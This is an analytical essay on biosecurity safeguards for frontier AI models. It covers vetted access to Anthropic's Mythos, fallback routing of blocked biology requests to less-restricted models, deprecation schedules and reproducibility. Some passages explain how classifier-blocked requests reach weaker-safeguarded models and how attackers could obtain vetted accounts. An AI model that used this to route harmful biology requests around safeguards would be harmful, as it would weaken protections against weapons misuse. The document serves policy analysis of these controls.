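Anthropic's published conditions for Mythos put more emphasis on its own monitoring. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, and a drug company may not want its unpublished research on another company's computers for that long. To address this, Anthropic offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores prompts and responses in the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated safety checks on them there. Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that this gives customers complete privacy.

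Until that system is available, some cybersecurity customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data can keep those terms for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's page on the model lists no such exception for life scientists. Retaining data makes sense for biology, because a harmful project may look innocent until someone reads several weeks of requests together. The new system could still allow that kind of review within one customer's records, but a project split among several customers may be harder to spot.

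#### The cost of a mistake

Vetted access weakens fallback if an attacker can get it. Let v be the share of attackers who obtain a vetted account, whether by deception, by theft or by working for an approved organisation. They have the top model's full help, so the benefit of fallback shrinks to:

(1 − v) × r × (T − max(W, S))

In the earlier model's starting example, fallback removed 4.75 percentage points of risk. That reduction shrinks to about 4.66 points if 2% of attackers get a vetted account, and to 3.3 points if 30% do.

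For novices acting alone, v is probably tiny, since they would need an organisation with a record of biology research. It could be much larger for well-resourced teams, which may already work in a real institute or be able to set one up. Vetted access therefore weakens fallback most against the teams that the broad biology restrictions were partly meant to stop. That is a reason to monitor vetted accounts closely and give them only the model and permissions their work requires, but not a good reason to abolish vetted access. Without it, the most capable models would be of little use for developing the vaccines and drugs that make the risk worth taking.

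#### Individuals and small laboratories

Both companies vet organisations, which leaves out independent researchers and anyone whose employer won't apply. It also leaves out a graduate student at a university with no agreement, even if the student's work is plainly beneficial.

Small laboratories can apply, but OpenAI's terms will be harder for them. A laboratory of four people can't easily divide sensitive duties among its staff, and the person responsible for insider threats may be the one who uses the model most. OpenAI may accept a laboratory that lacks some of these controls, because the form asks applicants to mark those that apply. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the customer's access credentials in a way that breaks the terms and a third party brings a claim over it. As written, this seems to include use by a thief. A start-up might not survive such a claim,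 though a large drug company can insure against it.

Excluding individuals makes some sense because a developer can check much less about them than about an organisation, which has premises, records, a reputation and somebody who can investigate a complaint. But developers could vet individuals with help from bodies that already know them, such as funders, professional societies or biosafety committees. A researcher whose committee has approved a project could then apply to use the weakest model that would do the job, for that project only.

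Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 one-year subscriptions to its ordinary products for individual scientists, with standard seats free and premium seats discounted to $15 a month. A subscription doesn't verify a scientist for access to restricted biology, so a virologist with a free seat still gets Opus 5's answers to dual-use questions, while a colleague at a verified company may get answers from Mythos.

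Anthropic decides which drug developers can use Mythos and may one day compete with some of them, which makes its choice of customers more sensitive. It has built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area for physical biology experiments, and in June it announced that it would start drug programmes. The overlap with its customers may be small, because Anthropic said the programmes would be in areas that traditional companies don't find financially attractive, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic's work with the US government on access to Mythos could provide an outside check if officials see the applications that Anthropic rejects as well as those it accepts.

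## How retirement and migration change what people can reach

People can use a model only while its developer keeps serving it, whether they reach it through vetting, through a fallback or by picking it from a menu. Anthropic has deprecated most Claude models about a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. Each retirement removes a possible fallback model, and the models that remain are usually newer and more capable.

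### From release to retirement

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes four stages. Anthropic fully supports an active model and stops updating a legacy one. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has set a retirement date and recommends a replacement. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. For its current models, it also lists an earliest possible retirement date, a year after release.

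The 60-day promise doesn't seem to cover Mythos, because Anthropic offers the model only to vetted organisations. A laboratory that builds a long project around Mythos may therefore have less protection than an ordinary customer.

OpenAI promises longer notice, with at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, though it may give only two weeks for previews. It can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without stating a reason, and a developer on OpenAI's forum objected that this was less than the required notice. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity.

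Google promises advance notice in *Gemini deprecations* but sets no minimum notice period. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, Google deprecated the model on 1 December and planned to redirect its requests to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, two months after the release.

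Google often redirects requests for an old model instead of letting them fail. Since 8 October, for example, it has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. This keeps customers' software running, but a developer who misses the announcement may not realise that the model has changed.

#### Apps, APIs and cloud platforms

A company can remove a model from its app long before removing it from its API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, but OpenAI plans to keep it in the API until April 2027. GPT-5.5 was due to leave ChatGPT in October 2026, and in mid-November OpenAI still had no API retirement date for it. At the end of August, OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex, its coding tool, for people using a ChatGPT login but kept it for those using an API key.

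Anthropic has also kept a model in its API after removing it from its website. The developer Bill Hong, in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, gave 15 May 2026 as the day Sonnet 4.5 would leave the model menu on Claude's website. It remained available through the API until 30 November.

Apps can also give shorter notice before retiring a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* reported that ChatGPT users got 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5. Conversations started with a retired model continue on a newer one, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* warns that the outputs may differ. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces can turn on older models during a transition, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

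A model retired from its developer's API may still be available through a cloud platform with different retirement dates. Anthropic's schedule covers the platforms it operates, while Amazon Bedrock and the version of Google Cloud that Google manages set their own. Private DevOps describes a similar split between OpenAI's API and Microsoft's Azure.

For biological safety, the last platform to drop a model matters most. If a model has weak safeguards, removing it from the app stops casual users, but anyone who can write a short program can still use it through an API. Developers can reduce this risk by closing old models to new customers. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defined a deprecated model as one that only existing customers could use, but the December version omits this restriction. In September, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them,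 although it said the reason was to save capacity.

### The weakest available model gets better

In early 2026, customers could still use Claude Haiku 3, a small model from March 2024, through Anthropic's API. By December, the oldest Claude model available there was Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Its earliest retirement date has passed, so Anthropic can retire it too after giving notice.

Free users are also getting better models. OpenAI has been making GPT-5.6 Luna the default on its free and Go plans, and in November Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen with a free API tier. Google has also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so requests for a former flagship now go to a model from its faster, cheaper line.

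These changes are not a measure of biological ability, since a developer could make a small model better at programming without making it much better at virology. But a developer can only fall back to a model it still runs. If every model it runs is good enough to help a novice with a known weapon, falling back to the weakest one no longer prevents that help.

### How the fallback models have changed

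Anthropic's first biology fallback relied on users to switch models themselves. When Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, it had filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* told blocked users that they could continue with Sonnet 4, which had "different safety measures" and might be able to help. For developers, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* suggested writing code to retry blocked requests on Sonnet 4 automatically. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2 standard. It was sending people to a model with weaker safeguards because it considered that model less capable.

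The table gives the biology fallback for each model. Dates marked "from" are the earliest on which Anthropic might retire a model.

| Model the user chose | Released | Retirement | Biology fallback model | Fallback model released | Fallback model's retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 |
| Fable 5, at launch | June 2026 | From 9 June 2027 | Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | From 28 May 2027 |
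| Fable 5, by August | June 2026 | From 9 June 2027 | Opus 5 | July 2026 | From 24 July 2027 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | From 1 September 2027 | Opus 5 | July 2026 | From 24 July 2027 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | From 22 September 2027 | Opus 5 | July 2026 | From 24 July 2027 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | From 9 November 2027 | Opus 5 | July 2026 | From 24 July 2027 |

Opus 5, the fallback model for Fable 5, is six weeks newer than Fable 5. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback, everyone whose biology questions Fable blocked got answers from a more capable model than before, although Fable hadn't changed.

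#### Why cybersecurity stayed on Opus 4.8

Fable's blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, but its blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 has different safeguards in the two domains. Anthropic gives Opus 5 about the same biology safeguards as Opus 4.8, so it can answer many of the questions that Fable blocks. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own classifiers and passes higher-risk requests to Opus 4.8, so many of Fable's blocked requests would fall back a second time if Fable sent them to Opus 5.

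Anthropic seems to choose the newest model whose safeguards in that domain allow an answer. It hasn't stated this rule, but the rule also fits a third domain. Opus 5.5 has a classifier for some work on developing advanced language models and passes those requests to Opus 5, which has no such classifier.

If that is how Anthropic chooses, it gives usefulness a lot of weight. It could have used a much weaker model, such as Haiku 4.5, if it only wanted to minimise biological risk.

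In June, Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its classifiers on did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. When a classifier catches nearly everything, the fallback model determines how much help users get, and a developer can increase that help by changing the fallback model without changing the top model.

### When a fallback model retires

Sonnet 4 retired five and a half months before Sonnet 4.5, the model it was supposed to back up. A developer whose code followed Anthropic's advice to retry on Sonnet 4 would have started getting errors in June.

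The same thing could happen to Opus 5. Anthropic could retire it as early as 24 July 2027, but won't retire Fable 5.2 until at least 9 November. Anthropic could easily keep Opus 5 for longer, but if it doesn't, it will need a new biology fallback.

Opus 5.5, the next Opus model, is the obvious successor to Opus 5 as the fallback. Anthropic would first have to loosen Opus 5.5's biology safeguards, because the model now passes dual-use questions to Opus 5. Blocked users would then fall back to a model that Anthropic restricted because it was better at biology, which would reduce the benefit of fallback.

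A newer small model might be safer, if tests showed that it was worse at biology than Opus 5.

Anthropic could also keep Opus 5 running only for fallback. It retires models to free up capacity for new ones, and a model that answered only blocked requests would need much less capacity than one that anyone could choose. Users would eventually find its answers dated, but its biological ability would stay close to what Anthropic had tested. This looks like the best option for the next year or two, especially since biology fallbacks have already dropped sharply.

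Anthropic could also refuse these requests instead of sending them to a fallback model. If Opus 5 retired and every remaining model blocked the same requests, an attacker whose requests were caught would have only outside sources. With the numbers from the starting example and a classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests, refusal would then remove 6.65 percentage points of risk, compared with 4.75 for fallback. But legitimate researchers without vetted access would also lose the answers they now get from Opus 5.

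### What researchers lose when they migrate

Retirement takes away models, such as Sonnet 4, that researchers may have chosen because those models had fewer restrictions. Hong named Sonnet 4.6 as the recommended replacement at the time, and Anthropic treats that model as CB-1. A biologist who followed the recommendation got a stronger model with stricter biology safeguards.

Users will next have to make such a move by 22 January 2027, when Opus 4.5 retires. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the replacement. Opus 4.5 predates the broad biology restrictions, whereas Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable's. A virologist who switches will therefore have a more generally capable model but will no longer get direct answers to many dual-use questions.

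This may not leave the virologist worse off in the app, because Opus 5 will answer those questions and is newer than Opus 4.5. On the API, the questions fall back to Opus 5 only if the developer has set that up. Choosing Opus 5 from the start avoids the problem for as long as Anthropic keeps the model available.

OpenAI's users face a similar change. o3, which OpenAI classed below its High threshold in biology, is due to leave the API on 11 December 2026. OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model that presumably has the safeguards OpenAI applies to High models, as the reasoning version of GPT-5 did. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are due to follow in January.

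OpenAI's retirements can also affect users differently depending on their permissions. OpenAI is retiring GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview model for cybersecurity, in February 2027 and recommends replacing it with the "most capable cyber model available to you." Two customers who used the same model may therefore move to models of very different ability. OpenAI could handle GPT-Rosalind's successors in biology the same way.

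Retiring an old model can help safety. If a developer misjudged a model's biological ability in 2025, retirement limits how long the mistake lasts. But a developer can't retire an open-weight model such as gpt-oss once people have copies. That permanence gives researchers who are tired of changing models a good reason to use open-weight ones, but it also benefits attackers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

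In June 2026, within weeks of the launch, Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US export-control directive. It apologised to customers and said it was working to restore access. After the government approved, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for what it called "a set of US organizations". Fable 5 also came back.

The usual notice periods didn't protect customers, because they apply to planned retirements. Anthropic's notices of the suspension named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so people could still use the Opus models. In effect, the directive moved everyone to a lower tier of models, whatever subject they were working on.

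The suspension probably didn't reduce biological risk much more than the fallback already did. In the starting example, fallback removes 4.75 percentage points of risk, while taking away the top model entirely removes 5. The extra quarter of a point comes from attackers the classifier would have missed. The case for suspension is stronger if the classifier is poor. If it catches only 60% of harmful requests, fallback removes 3 points and suspension still removes 5.

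The public notices don't give biology as the reason for the directive, and cybersecurity may have mattered more. Export controls limit which countries and people can receive a technology, whereas Anthropic vets organisations by their identity and purpose. Before the launch, Anthropic had been extending its Mythos cybersecurity programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Returning Mythos 5 only to US organisations would have excluded partners that Anthropic had already accepted.

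The suspension shows that a government can remove a closed model's top tier quickly, and later allow it back for selected users.

### Reproducing results when the model changes

Scientists normally expect a repeated analysis to give roughly the same result, but this is hard to achieve with any commercial language model because its answers vary from run to run. IntuitionLabs cites a preprint covering 480 data analyses across six models. Even with the randomness setting at zero, some runs led to different conclusions about the same question. Anthropic has since removed that setting from its newest API version.

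Fallback adds a worse problem because it doesn't happen at random. Suppose a team uses Fable to grade the strength of evidence in 1,000 research abstracts, and the classifier sends 40 to Opus 5. Most of those 40 will probably be about subjects such as virology or toxicology. If Opus grades more harshly, the team might conclude that virology has weaker evidence than other fields, when much of the difference came from the change of model. Repeating the analysis wouldn't reveal the error, because the same abstracts would probably fall back again.

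Even when the model name stays the same, the model that answers may change. A team that sent Fable 5 the same dual-use question in June and September could have got its answer from Opus 4.8 the first time and Opus 5 the second, rather than from Fable.

Recording which model answered shows where the model changed, but it doesn't make the answers comparable. IntuitionLabs suggests turning off automatic switching, so that a blocked request stops the work instead of going to another model. A team could also run the whole analysis on Opus 5, which has no biology fallback. The team would lose some of Fable's ability on the other 960 abstracts, but the comparison between subjects would be fairer.

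Google's redirects cause a similar problem after a model is retired. Since 1 December, a script that requests Gemini 2.5 Pro has received answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash. An error would be more annoying, but the researcher would then know that the original experiment can no longer run.

Retirement also makes research on biological risk harder to repeat. Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the models it compared in its 2025 trial, on the same day in June 2026. Even before then, outsiders needed Anthropic's help to repeat the trial, because it used versions of the models without safeguards. A new trial could show how much uplift has grown by comparing one of those models with a current one, but only if Anthropic agreed to run the old model again.

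### Retesting and preserving old models

What people can do with a model may change after its release, even though its weights stay the same. The model can use newer design software, read reports written by stronger models, and work for longer at lower cost. For example, extra time and such reports helped Opus 4.8 with RNA design. A developer's judgment of a fallback model can therefore become outdated while the model is still in use.

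Developers retest some older models. In July, Anthropic published new scores for Opus 4.8 on a harder chemistry test so that it could compare Opus 5 with it. But a developer can publish a new score without reconsidering the model's capability class. None of the three companies' retirement policies requires the developer to reassess an old model's biological risk, although Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports cover all its models and would be a natural place to do so.

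Anthropic should retest Opus 5 first, because so many blocked biology questions go to it. The company could repeat the automated tests and the small protein-design experiment whenever an important new tool appears. If Opus 5 did much better than before, Anthropic could tighten the classifiers without waiting to retire the model.

Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of retired models for the long term. This makes it possible to retest them or offer them again, but gives users no right to either. A scientist who tries to repeat an analysis with Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API still gets an error. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again but hasn't set a date.

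If Anthropic brings old models back, it shouldn't assume that their original safeguards are still adequate. Anthropic judged in May 2025 that Sonnet 4 didn't need ASL-3 protections, based on what people could do with it then. Someone using it in 2028 could combine it with free biological software released in the three years since. Giving access only to researchers who need to check earlier results would carry less risk than a public release and meet most of the scientific need.
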